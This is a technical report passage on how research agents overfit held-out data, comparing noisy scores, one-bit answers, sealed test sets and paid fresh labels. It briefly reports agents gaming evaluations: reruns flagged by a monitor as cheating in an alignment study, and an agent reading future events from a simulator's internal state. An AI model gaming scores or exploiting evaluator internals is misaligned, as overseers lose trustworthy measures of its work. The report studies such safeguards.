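Averaging works only if the operator draws new noise for each answer. It does not reduce the error from the choice of holdout examples, which is the same every time. It also uses up the privacy budget. On 5,000 examples, each score with Laplace noise of this size adds a privacy loss of 0.028, so 44 scores add up to 1.24 under basic composition. One score per model with noise of 0.21 points would be just as informative, with a total privacy loss of only 0.27. Under a filter that adds up squared losses, the two options use the same amount of the budget.

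Noise does more damage when the agent picks the best of many candidates. Let the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s and the noise a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, the candidate with the highest of k scores is better than the average candidate by

e_k · s²/√(s² + σ²)

on average, where e_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables. For 20 candidates, e_k is 1.87. With s = 0.5 points and no noise, the agent gains 0.93 points by picking the winner. With noise of 1 point, it gains 0.42.

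The agent would need to test nearly 40,000 candidates once each to make up the difference. Scoring the same candidates repeatedly helps more. Scoring the 20 candidates four times each raises the gain to 0.66 points, whereas using the same 80 scores to test 80 candidates once each raises it to only 0.54 and requires four times as much training.

### Small gains below a threshold

Thresholded release hinders the search in a different way, by hiding small improvements. Suppose an agent finds ten changes that each raise accuracy by 0.2 points, and the Ladder's step size η is 1 point. An improvement must be at least half a step, or 0.5 points, to produce a new score, so the Ladder returns "no change" every time. If the agent reverts each change, it loses 2 points of real progress.

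The agent could keep the unreported changes and build on them. With a hurdle of exactly 1 point, the sixth change would then trigger a report, because the total gain would be 1.2 points. But a real search also produces harmful changes, and the agent would keep those too.

A fairer example has ten changes that each raise accuracy by 0.2 points and ten that each lower it by 0.2 points. The mechanism compares each changed model with the current best on 5,000 held-out examples. Exactly one of the two models is correct on 4% of them, so the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The table gives the expected results for three rules.

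| Gain needed to accept a change | Good changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| More than one standard error (0.28 points) | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| More than 1 point | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The most permissive rule makes the most errors but gives the best final model. An agent with full scores that kept every measured gain would do exactly as well as one with yes-or-no answers, since both would make the same decisions. The size of the holdout limits both agents here. However, the permissive rule accepts about ten changes, more than the seven improvements that the one-bit experiment allowed. Requiring a margin saves the improvement budget for larger gains but misses small ones.

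### When "better or worse" is almost as useful as a number

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied this question for an optimiser that adjusts d numerical settings to minimise a function f and can make T queries. In one version of the problem, each query returns f(x) plus random noise. In the other, the optimiser names two points x and y and learns only which one seems better. This answer is right with probability at least

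½ + min{ δ₀, μ·|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1) }

where δ₀ and μ are positive constants and κ describes how quickly comparisons become unreliable as the two points get closer in value. Comparing two scores with Gaussian noise corresponds to κ = 2, so the advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to the gap.

For κ = 2, the best possible error is of order √(d/T), whether queries return numerical scores or only comparisons. Jamieson and colleagues' optimiser, which uses only comparisons, comes within a factor of about d of this limit. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many queries whether or not the optimiser receives numerical scores. Close to the optimum, good candidates differ by less than the noise, so the extra digits in a score are mostly noise.

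Reliable comparisons reduce the error much faster. If κ = 1, an answer is equally likely to be right however small the gap, and the error shrinks exponentially with √(T/d). The optimiser picks one setting at a time, at random, and searches for its best value. When answers can be wrong, it repeats each comparison until the result is reliable enough.

An optimiser can tune a single setting, such as the learning rate, using only comparisons if answers are exact and the loss falls steadily to one minimum and then rises. It keeps an interval that contains the minimum, along with the best point found so far inside it, and tries a second point in the interval. The point with the higher loss becomes the new end of the interval, which shrinks to 62% of its previous length. After ten comparisons, less than 1% of the original interval remains. Every comparison is between a new point and the best so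 far, so a one-bit Ladder would give the optimiser all the information it needs.

A numeric score is much more useful when it is precise and the agent can model how it depends on the agent's choices. If the loss is exactly a parabola in the learning rate, the agent can calculate the minimum from exact scores at three learning rates. Numeric scores also help an agent decide whether a small gain justifies a slower model, or which of two failed ideas came closer to working.

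These theorems apply to smooth, bowl-shaped functions, but a research agent edits programs. They also assume the optimiser can compare any two points and repeat a comparison with new noise. The one-bit Ladder compares each model only with the record holder and gives the same answer if the agent resubmits the model. A model that sets the record by luck therefore keeps it until another model beats its score.

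### Noisy scores in conventional tuning

Earlier evidence that noise can ruin a search comes from tuning hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm. *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2023) simulated federated learning, where a model trains on data that stay on many users' phones. Only some phones are available at any moment, so each evaluation uses a sample of them. The server adds Laplace noise to the average accuracy to hide any one user's contribution.

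The researchers tuned five settings on two image datasets and two text datasets with four methods:

- Random search trains 16 random configurations and picks the one with the best score.
- The Tree Parzen Estimator (TPE) uses earlier scores to choose promising configurations.
- Hyperband starts many configurations, scores them after a short period of training and drops the worst, and repeats this until few remain.
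- BOHB combines Hyperband's early stopping with choices based on earlier scores.

Without noise, either Hyperband or BOHB did best on each dataset. With a sample of 1% of the phones and a total privacy loss of 100, that method became the worst on each dataset. In several cases, Hyperband or BOHB ended up with a model no better than random guessing.

Sampling alone raised the median error of random search by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on the other datasets, and about 100 phones were enough to remove most of this effect. Users' data also differ, so a configuration that works well on one phone may do badly overall. When the researchers favoured phones on which a model already did well, the error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% at low sampling rates, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

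The scale of the privacy noise for separate scores was M/(ε·m), where M is the number of evaluations, ε the total privacy loss and m the number of phones in the sample. For CIFAR-10, a 1% sample of the phones was a single phone. With 16 evaluations and ε = 100, the formula gives a scale of 16 percentage points. Noise alone would then reverse the order of two configurations 10 points apart 35% of the time.

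Hyperband and BOHB make many early evaluations, after little training, and never return to a configuration they drop. For these decisions, Kuo and colleagues added noise that grows with the number of rounds and the number of configurations kept in each round. They suspect that these methods also tolerate extra noise poorly because their early evaluations are already unreliable.

Limiting overfitting on a holdout of 5,000 examples requires a total privacy loss of about 0.03, so a loss of 100 is thousands of times too large. The noise in this experiment therefore seriously damaged the search, even though that much noise would give the operator of a queried holdout no useful guarantee against overfitting.

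Tuning on public proxy data helped. The researchers ran random search without noise on a different dataset, then used the best configuration to train one model on the phones. Settings transferred well between the two image datasets and between the two text datasets, and the results were competitive even against noise-free tuning on the phones' own data. A badly matched proxy could do worse than choosing settings at random, but at a privacy loss of 1, even some poorly matched proxies did better than tuning with noisy scores from the phones' own data.

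### Fewer examples and more candidates

Operators can also make scores noisier by computing them on fewer examples, which saves money that the agent can spend on more candidates. In *RoboPhD*, Borthwick, Ash and Galczak (2026) tested this tradeoff with language models that improve small programs, many of which call a language model themselves. Each search had 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one program on one example. On abstract reasoning puzzles, a search could cost up to $375 in model fees.

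The researchers compared two systems that use a validation set to choose among programs. GEPA keeps every program that is best on at least one validation example, while an adaptation of Autoresearch keeps or reverts each change. GEPA's budget allowed full evaluation of only about 7 programs with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100.

| Task and measure | System | Test result with 200 validation examples | Test result with 100 |
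|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI puzzles (% correct) | GEPA | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| | Autoresearch | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| Cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | GEPA | 92.5 | 89.3 |
| | Autoresearch | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| Database queries (% correct) | GEPA | 57.2 | 60.4 |
| | Autoresearch | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| Questions on financial reports (% correct) | GEPA | 37.9 | 40.0 |
| | Autoresearch | 45.9 | 48.2 |

The smaller validation set gave a better final program in all eight comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, that would happen one time in 256. But the paper gives one result per setting, and a difference of 1 point on 400 test puzzles could easily be luck.

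The formula for picking the best of k candidates can be used to work out when this trade is worthwhile. For programs that are right about half the time, a score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points on 200 examples and 5.0 on 100. Picking the best of 13 programs scored on 100 examples beats picking the best of 7 scored on 200 if the programs' true accuracies have a standard deviation above about 3.4 points. A spread that large is plausible here, since the searches improved accuracy on the puzzles from 28% to between 50% and 67%. Late in a search, when candidates differ by half a point, the larger validation set is better by the same calculation.

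RoboPhD, the system Borthwick and colleagues propose, has no validation set. In each round, three programs compete on 20 randomly chosen training examples. The system then updates their Elo ratings, a method from chess for ranking players who have not all played each other, and a language model writes a new program after reading a detailed report on the errors. RoboPhD beat both other systems on three of the four tasks. But it differs from them in other ways, such as having the language model test and revise each new program. Without that step, its accuracy on the financial questions fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving up validation.

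RoboPhD's individual rounds are very noisy. The paper considers three programs with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, and calculates that the best one ranks first in 45% of rounds with 20 examples, compared with 33% by chance. The 45% appears to include ties for first place. Because RoboPhD breaks ties at random, the best program would win only about 37% of rounds. The ratings recover some of the lost information by combining rounds. After 30 rounds, the best program has the highest rating 47% of the time.

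These experiments measured success on separate test data, which is essential when validation sets are small. If 13 programs were equally good and their validation scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score would be about 8 points too high on average.

### Language-model agents with wrong or minimal feedback

In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), researchers told language models that all their answers were incorrect, or that all were correct, regardless of the truth. In two comparisons, GPT-5 mini's performance fell by 2.5% and 0.6%, and o4-mini's fell by 12.8% and 4.6%. A stronger model may rely more on its own judgement when feedback makes no sense.

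*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that adds a skill to its library only after testing it. The researchers reversed 20% of the success and failure labels during the search and warned the model that labels might be wrong. Results stayed robust, but the agent cautiously kept a narrow set of skills and used them in only 28 of 420 test episodes. In *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025), researchers reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the evaluation results. The noise was partly offset by comments on each turn of a conversation, which did not depend on those results.

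Some agents make little use of feedback even when it is accurate. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model that adjusts a predictive model using a small number of laboratory measurements. Replacing a detailed diagnostic report with a single score changed the average quality of the predicted rankings by only 0.0006. Repeated feedback had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation at the start, and the language model's changes produced rankings no better than those from random changes. If coarse feedback does not worsen results in an experiment, the reason may therefore only be that the agent could not have used more detail.

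That is probably not what happened in the one-bit experiment. Its agents improved substantially over their first models, while agents that Bertran and colleagues gave an empty prompt did only about as well as those first models. Prior knowledge gave the agents a good start, but they needed feedback to improve further.

### Why one bit cost so little and noise so much

Bertran and colleagues suggest that their agents mostly chose among very different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. Typical improvements were several times the standard deviation of a score. In the federated experiments, the noise could be larger than the difference between a good and a mediocre configuration.

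A one-bit answer is coarse but exact. It correctly identifies which model did better on thousands of examples, and both models are scored on the same examples, so much of the chance variation in their scores cancels out. In the federated experiments, by contrast, different phones evaluated different configurations and the server drew new noise each time, so none of the variation cancelled out. According to the theory of search by comparisons, this difference matters more than whether the agent sees a number.

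Prior knowledge also reduces how much feedback a search needs. A language model can propose a standard recipe for image classification and needs the holdout only to choose among a few sensible variants, whereas random search and Hyperband start without information about which learning rates work. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of agents that optimise code for particular hardware, concludes that language models are good at exploiting prior knowledge but weak at open-ended search. Feedback helped when the models had plenty of relevant knowledge but could destabilise the search when they had little. One-bit feedback may therefore impair the search more on unfamiliar problems than it did on well-known datasets.

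These explanations are hard to separate because the two experiments used different searchers, tasks and amounts of data. No published experiment appears to have compared one-bit answers with noisy scores using the same research agents and the same guarantee against overfitting.

On a small holdout, adding noise would be unlikely to do well in such a test. To get a guarantee similar to the one-bit mechanism's 4.7 points for 50 queries on 5,000 examples, an operator using basic composition would have to add noise with a scale of about 21 points to each score. Even two scores that truly differ by 5 points would then come out in the wrong order about 44% of the time.

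### Rich feedback from development data

An agent can also get search signal from a development set kept separate from the protected data, where it can see full scores, error reports and even the examples themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, propose this division for research agents by analogy with fuzz testing, which finds bugs by running a program on vast numbers of altered inputs.

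Few of those inputs crash the program, so crashes alone give a fuzzer little guidance. Modern fuzzers also record which branches of the program each input reaches, and alter the inputs that reach new branches. This coverage guides the search, but an input counts as finding a bug only if it fails a separate check, for example by crashing the program. He and colleagues want research agents to have a similarly easy-to-obtain sign of progress after every experiment. A protected validator would decide which results count as discoveries and return a verdict but never a score.

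Some experimental evidence supports giving agents detailed feedback during a search. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write and revise programs for simulated robots. The agents got feedback from training episodes, and the researchers measured success on new arrangements of the same tasks. The initial programs succeeded 3% of the time. Success rose to 25% when agents learned only how each episode ended, 36% when they learned the result of each motion, and 52% when they learned the result of each meaningful step, such as locating an object.

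The largest gain was on a task where the robot hangs up a wrench. Agents that saw only the outcome kept revising the final reach, although the error was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Feedback on each step revealed this error and raised success from 7% to 90%. On a syringe-packing task, however, success was 50% with feedback on each step, compared with 90% with feedback on whole episodes.

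The form of the detail also matters. *MoMHa* (2026) tested a system that rewrites the code around a language model. On a synthetic text-classification task, the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores only, 57.0% with full records of each run, and 34.9% with scores and a written summary. The paper attributes the summaries' poor result to their hiding which step had failed. In *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026), a language model planned the search for solutions to combinatorial problems. On one problem, a search with feedback only on solutions stopped improving by the 20th evaluation, while one that also used information about its own progress kept improving. On another, both stopped improving after about 40 evaluations, but the search with more feedback had higher scores.

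He and colleagues give one example of their own, from a benchmark where an agent must discover the laws of a simulated physical world. They reviewed 31 earlier runs and found that some agents failed by submitting laws that did not fit their own data. Others submitted laws that fit all their data but were wrong, because those agents had tested only conditions in which the right and wrong laws gave the same results.

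The researchers therefore showed an agent two numbers after each experiment: how badly its current law fit the data, and the range of conditions it had tried. Both came from data the agent already had. In a world with three hidden types of particle, the agent without these numbers never found the right structure, and its explanation scored 0.4 against a pass mark of 0.75. When the agent had the numbers, it noticed the poor fit, tested whether the particles differed in strength and found the correct ratios. Its explanation scored 1.0, and its error in predicting the particles' paths was 90 times smaller.

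The paper calls this comparison of two runs in one world an existence proof. It also makes three predictions that nobody has yet tested in controlled experiments: signs of progress predict validated results, searches guided by those signs make more discoveries than repeated sampling does with the same resources, and protected validation reduces false discoveries.

The proposal is less clear about what the agent learns from the validator. One diagram shows the verdict returning to the search, but the description of another diagram rules out such feedback. A returned verdict is also an answer to an adaptive query, so an operator who returns verdicts would need a budget for them or a test that becomes stricter as the search goes on.

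REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues tested, already divides feedback this way, and its agent gained as much accuracy as one with full scores on the holdout. This result supports the division better than the physics example does, though it comes from a single classification task.

Development data can still mislead the agent, which may adapt to them and waste many experiments on changes that do not generalise, even if the validator rejects every one. *Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a final score alone cannot distinguish a reusable discovery from a change that merely fits the development feedback. Rich access also gives the agent more opportunities to cheat. While building their comparison, Borthwick and colleagues had to redesign the interface because the Autoresearch agent had read future events directly from the scheduling simulator's internal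 state.

Separating a development set from the holdout does little harm when labelled examples are plentiful or a good proxy exists. When examples are scarce, each one placed in the development set leaves one fewer for the holdout. If an operator splits 5,000 examples equally, the one-bit guarantee at the seventh improvement weakens from 4.7 points to 6.6. For the classification tasks in the one-bit experiment, where most improvements were large and the agents knew the standard methods, a development set would not have been worth the weaker guarantee. It makes more sense for problems like the robot tasks, where a score shows that a program failed but not which step to fix.

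## Keeping a final test set out of the search

The mechanisms described so far use the same held-out examples to guide the search and to measure its result. The main alternative is to use separate data for each purpose:

1. Before the search, set aside a queried holdout and a sealed test set.
2. Give the agent as many full scores on the queried holdout as it wants.
3. Choose the final model without using the sealed set, and freeze its code.
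4. Score the frozen model once on the sealed set and report that score.

Some medical researchers call the sealed test set a lock box, as in *Predicting recovery following stroke*. *I tried a bunch of things* (2020) recommends lock boxes because ordinary tuning can produce spurious results on random data, even with cross-validation.

Some systems, such as AIRA2, add a third set for choosing the final model. In the robot experiments by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, the agent saw only its training episodes. Five validation episodes determined when the search stopped and which program was kept, and the held-out episodes were used only to measure the result.

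### What one sealed score guarantees

The final model does not depend on the sealed examples, so its score has the half-width for a single model, 1.9 percentage points with 5,000 examples. The number of queries, the number of agents and the level of detail in the feedback do not change this half-width, as long as no information about the sealed set reaches the search.

The operator can also score several finalists with little loss of precision by naming them all before opening the test set. The half-width is 2.3 points for five finalists and 2.9 for 150. However, the top score will tend to be too high. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) forbids agents to use the test evaluator to guide their search, but defines the best result as the candidate with the highest test score. An operator who picked the final model that way would be using the test set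 for selection.

An operator can use held-out data to track a search without influencing it, as long as the agent never sees the results. In *From Search to Research* (2026), agents look for signals that help predict financial returns. After every iteration, the system freezes the best candidate and tests it on held-out data, but never shows the agent the results.

A sealed set cannot help the search. If the queried holdout has misled the agent, the sealed score shows that the final model is poor, but only after the agent has used up its computing budget. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a system that makes the software around language models more efficient, has this limitation. It rejects any candidate that fails the final validation and does not optimise it further.

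A small sealed set may also give an imprecise estimate. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* kept data from 186 infants in a lock box until the researchers had registered all their methods. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.77, but only 19 of the infants were positive cases, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.64 to 0.90 by a standard approximation.

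### When a sealed score guides new work

According to *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026), held-out results that guide a later revision become ordinary feedback, and the revision needs a fresh held-out evaluation.

The transcript formula shows how much one such use weakens the guarantee. Suppose an operator scores a final model on 5,000 sealed examples, gives the agent the result and lets it continue. If the agent learns only whether the model passed, the half-width for its next final model is 2.1 points instead of 1.9. If it learns the exact score, the half-width is 3.5 points. After nine pass-or-fail verdicts, the half-width for the tenth model is 3.2 points. A reused sealed set is therefore a queried holdout with a small query budget. It can still give useful guarantees, but the operator has to set the rules for reuse in advance and widen the intervals.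 Ding and colleagues' rule is stricter and easier to follow.

In one experiment, agents chose 384 training examples from a pool of 3,840 to improve a language model's mathematics. The agents saw scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, and the search did not use the 2025 contest. Late in the search, the average score on the 2024 problems rose from 47.8% to 54.4%. On the 2025 problems, the average fell from a peak of 46.7% to 41.1%, still above the 33.3% from randomly chosen training examples.

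Ding and colleagues call this drop consistent with overfitting to the search signal. The evidence is weak, because each contest has only 30 problems and the averages cover three runs, which means the drop is from 42 to 37 solved problems out of 90. A researcher who saw this curve might want to go back to the model from the peak, but the 2025 contest would then have influenced the choice, so the model's score of 46.7% on it would no longer be an unbiased estimate.

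### Anthropic's ten alignment failures

In Anthropic's August 2026 study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents full scores and relied on separate tests to check the results. The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users against the evidence. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods to reduce it in a small open model.

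After each attempt, a separate evaluator returned numerical scores on three to five benchmarks, which averaged about 200 test examples each. The agents never saw these examples. For each benchmark, the evaluator also calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

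The researchers kept two further tests out of the search. One was a hidden benchmark for each failure, stored under a user account whose files the agents could not read. It used new scenarios, a different dataset or a different kind of task. The other was Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents situations and talks to the model under test to provoke the unwanted behaviour.

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin flip, this would happen in about one in 1,000 studies. This result is good evidence that the gains carried over, but it does not measure the overfitting gap, because the hidden benchmarks differ from the scored ones in content and difficulty.

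For the audit, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on each leaderboard and picked the one with the best score on the hidden benchmark. This made the hidden benchmark a selection set, as they acknowledge. The audit was the final test because it played no part in choosing the method. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

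Agents that optimised only one benchmark did much worse on benchmarks they had not optimised. One team worked on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it could query, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it was worse than no training. Three teams of eight agents then worked on jailbreaks, each team optimising a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods had an average effect close to zero on the three tests they had not optimised.

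Limiting queries would probably not have prevented this failure. The methods failed because the benchmark covered only a narrow version of the problem. They may have worked well on new examples from the same benchmark, with no overfitting gap. A sealed random sample from that benchmark would not have revealed the failure either. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents improve training data, therefore includes a hidden evaluation drawn from a different distribution with every task.

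Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The best agent method won on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas. But this comparison used the benchmarks that had guided the search, so selection from about 150 methods inflates the agents' score, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 equally good methods scored near 50% on 200 examples, with independent errors, the best score on one benchmark would be about 9 points too high. Averaging four such benchmarks would reduce the bias to about 4.6 points. The real bias is probably smaller, since the methods were similar and the evaluator scored them on the same examples. The human researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

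The audit gives some reason to doubt the search's last gains. For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard and scored them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

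The winners did about as well in the audit as methods from the middle of the leaderboard. The differences near the top may have been mostly luck, or the later methods may have fit the benchmarks without improving behaviour elsewhere. Four methods per failure were too few to determine whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

Full scores also gave the agents a reason to rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of these were such reruns. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged attempts became the method that the study reported.

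### Materials prediction with a sealed outer set

In July 2026, Ning and colleagues tested individual research decisions on sealed data, rather than only the final model. They used ten tasks from Matbench, a benchmark for predicting the properties of inorganic materials. Agents made 701 attempts across seven searches. Each search could change only one part of the system, such as the input features or the type of model. The agents received average scores from five-fold cross-validation. After each search, the researchers froze its best code. They then compared all the frozen changes on an outer test set that no agent had seen.

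On nine of the ten tasks, the option with the best search score was also the best on the outer data. Choosing at random would pick the best option on about 2.3 tasks. Many of the gains were large, which made the right choice easier to identify. For example, new features reduced the error on the outer data by 34% on a task about atomic vibrations and by 48% on one about a class of crystals called perovskites.

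The exception was a task with only 128 test cases, the fewest of the six tasks that used crystal structure data. One change reduced the error from 42.85 to 38.79 in the search scores, but increased it from 25.53 to 26.11 on the outer data. In one search, adding more information about chemical composition also improved the search scores by an average of 1.4% but increased the outer error by an average of 3.0%.

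Ning and colleagues then saw in the outer results that new features had helped most on some tasks and a new model on others, so they combined the two without further tuning. The combination reduced error by an average of 26.3% across six tasks, compared with 19.0% for the best single change on each task. However, they measured it on the same outer data they had used to choose it, so under Ding and colleagues' rule it would need a fresh test. The bias is probably small, because they tried only one combination and it improved results on all six tasks. They also repeated the comparison on Matbench's five official test folds, but they do not treat this as a second independent test because four of the folds contain examples from the search.

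### Economic forecasts and a later period

With time series, the final test set can come from a later period than the data used in the search. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* asked agents to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. After each experiment, the agents saw the exact forecast error over 65 dates up to the end of 2016. The researcher added data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agents' workspace never contained them.

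The table gives each method's error divided by that of a simple average of the forecasts. A value below 1 beats the average.

| Method | Experiments | Search period | 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |
| Published method: average of up to six forecasters | – | 0.954 | 0.974 |

All three runs lost much of their advantage in the later period. Run 2 had appeared to reduce the error by 49%, but the figure fell to 19%. Run 3 had beaten run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average afterward. The published method lost much less, which suggests that the agents had adapted to the search period. That would be unsurprising given more than 200 exact scores on only 65 dates.

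But the later period differs in other ways, notably in including the pandemic. Leaving out 2020 does not change the order of the three runs. The period also has only 36 quarters, and neither run 1 nor run 2 beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin. The language model may also have learned about the economy after 2016 from its training data. The paper therefore describes the later test as a guardrail, not proof.

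### The data cost of sealing and rationing

Sealing the test set takes far fewer examples than rationing access to it if the operator needs only one guaranteed score. The table shows how many examples each approach requires for a half-width of 4.7 points with 95% probability.

| Approach | Examples with a guarantee | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed set, opened once | 835 | Final model |
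| One-bit answers, 50 queries and seven improvements | 5,000 | All seven improvements |
| A new sealed set for each of seven models | 8,900 | All seven models |
| Exact scores for 50 queries on one set | 134,000 | Final model |

An operator with 5,000 held-out examples could seal 835 of them and let the agent request full scores on the other 4,165. Those scores would be only about 10% noisier than scores on all 5,000. The final model would have the same guarantee as with one-bit answers, and the agent would get much more information to guide its search. But the agent could still adapt to the 4,165 examples it queries, and the sealed set would give no guarantee for the models it tries before the final one.

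If the operator needs a guaranteed score at every improvement, rationing takes less data than a series of sealed sets. One-bit answers also let the search use all the held-out examples. Bertran and colleagues still kept a sealed set as large as the queried holdout for each of their eight tasks, to check the results independently. An operator who relies on their proof does not need this second set, and one who wants only a rough check could use a much smaller one.

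Rogers and colleagues found that, for a long series of numerical scores, reusing one set and adding noise to the scores can take less data than splitting the data, but only with large datasets. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) found that reuse had an advantage over splitting in comparisons that began with 500,000 examples and allowed errors of 10 points.

Sealing a test set also requires everyone to keep to the same split of the data, which *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out is difficult when several studies share a dataset. One team's sealed examples may be in another team's queried holdout, and the first team may then adopt a method that became popular because it scored well on those examples.

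## Collecting fresh test data and charging for queries

An operator who doubts that a test set is still unused can pay for new labeled examples. No team has adapted to them, so a score on them needs no correction for earlier queries. If the operator rations the old examples instead, the agent learns less from each experiment and runs more of them. The operator therefore has to compare the cost of new labels with the cost of the extra experiments.

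### What a labelled example costs

New text takes almost no work to turn into test data when the score is a language model's loss, because the model predicts the next word and the text already contains the right answer. Questions about the news are also easy to produce. *OKBench* (2025) describes Daily Oracle, a benchmark that automatically generates new forecasting questions from each day's articles.

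Simple human labels cost cents. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), crowdworkers have earned about $15 an hour for short questions that take 24 seconds each, or 10 cents per question. Experts who wrote and checked the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark earned about $100 an hour.

Expert-written problems cost far more. The mathematicians in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) received about $600 for a research-level problem with its variants and written solutions. Checking adds to the cost, and reviewers in *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) were paid $26 to judge only whether a problem was clearly stated. The research tasks in *FrontierScience* (2026) take at least three to five hours to solve, so one independent solution would cost $300 to $500 at GPQA's rate. Skipping such checks is risky. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists found errors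 in 30 of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter theory.

Automation can lower the cost of collecting fresh test data. Humanity's Last Exam, a test with questions from nearly 1,000 experts, had a $500,000 prize pool. *EternalMath* (2026) instead turns published theorems into problems whose answers a program can check, so most of the cost is for calls to language models.

For medical data, the obstacle may be a limited supply of new samples. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, point out that developers of many medical applications cannot draw new samples whenever they want. If positive cases were as common as in the cerebral palsy study, a test set with 100 of them would need almost 1,000 infants.

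The table shows what these prices mean for an operator who wants scores within 4.7 points of the truth with 95% probability.

| Work paid for | Price per example | One sealed set (835 examples) | One-bit answers to 50 queries (5,000) | A fresh sample for each of 50 queries (86,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker's answer | $0.10 | $84 | $500 | $8,600 |
| Expert's review of a problem statement | $26 | $22,000 | $130,000 | $2.2 million |
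| New research-level problem | $600 | $501,000 | $3 million | $52 million |

Fresh samples give the agent 50 full scores with a guarantee for each, while one-bit answers come with a guarantee only for the improvements. At 10 cents per label, fresh samples cost $8,100 more. The agents in the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues cost about $22.50 an hour, so the fresh samples would pay for themselves only if they saved about 360 hours of an agent's work. Bertran and colleagues saw no such loss from one-bit answers on any of their eight datasets. For tasks like those, even 10-cent labels would not be worth buying, but nearly free text still could be.

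### The Everlasting Database

Fresh data for every query is wasteful if the agent hardly overfits. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, proposed a scheme that reuses data until there is evidence of overfitting and charges for queries to pay for replacements. The operator chooses an accuracy τ and a failure probability β. With both set to 0.05, the scheme works like this:

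1. Buy two samples, S and T, of about 36,500 examples each.
2. For each query, compute the model's score on both samples.
3. If the scores differ by no more than τ/2, or 2.5 points, return the score on S plus random noise. The noise is Gaussian but truncated, so that it never exceeds τ/4, or 1.25 points.
4. If the scores differ by more, or the round has reached its query limit, halt. Buy two new samples, each three times as large, and answer the query on those.

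The operator can then release the old samples as training data. The query limit is 569 in the first round and grows exponentially with the size of the samples.

Every answer is accurate to within τ because three errors add up to at most τ: up to τ/4 from the noise, up to τ/2 from the difference between the scores on S and T, and up to τ/4 from the error of the score on T. The error on T stays small because, until the round halts, the agent learns from T only that the two scores agreed every time, which is a single possible sequence of outcomes. The union bound for models chosen in advance therefore applies to T, however the agent uses the answers from S.

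The noise, by contrast, is meant to slow overfitting to S, using methods from differential privacy, so that the two samples keep agreeing for longer. Woodworth and colleagues truncate the noise because a round can include a huge number of queries, and ordinary Gaussian noise would eventually produce a large error by chance.

### Who pays for the next sample

The database charges for queries in labelled examples, at one of two rates. The usual charge for query number i is 96/(τ²i) examples. At an accuracy of 5 points (τ = 0.05), that is 38,400 labels for the first query, 3,840 for the tenth and 67 for the 569th. If the first round reaches its limit, these charges total about 266,000 labels, more than the 219,000 needed for the next two samples.

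A query that ends the round early is charged for all the labels that earlier queries haven't covered. If the tenth query ended the round, the first nine would have covered about 109,000 labels, and the tenth would be charged for the other 111,000. At 10 cents per label, that query would cost $11,100.

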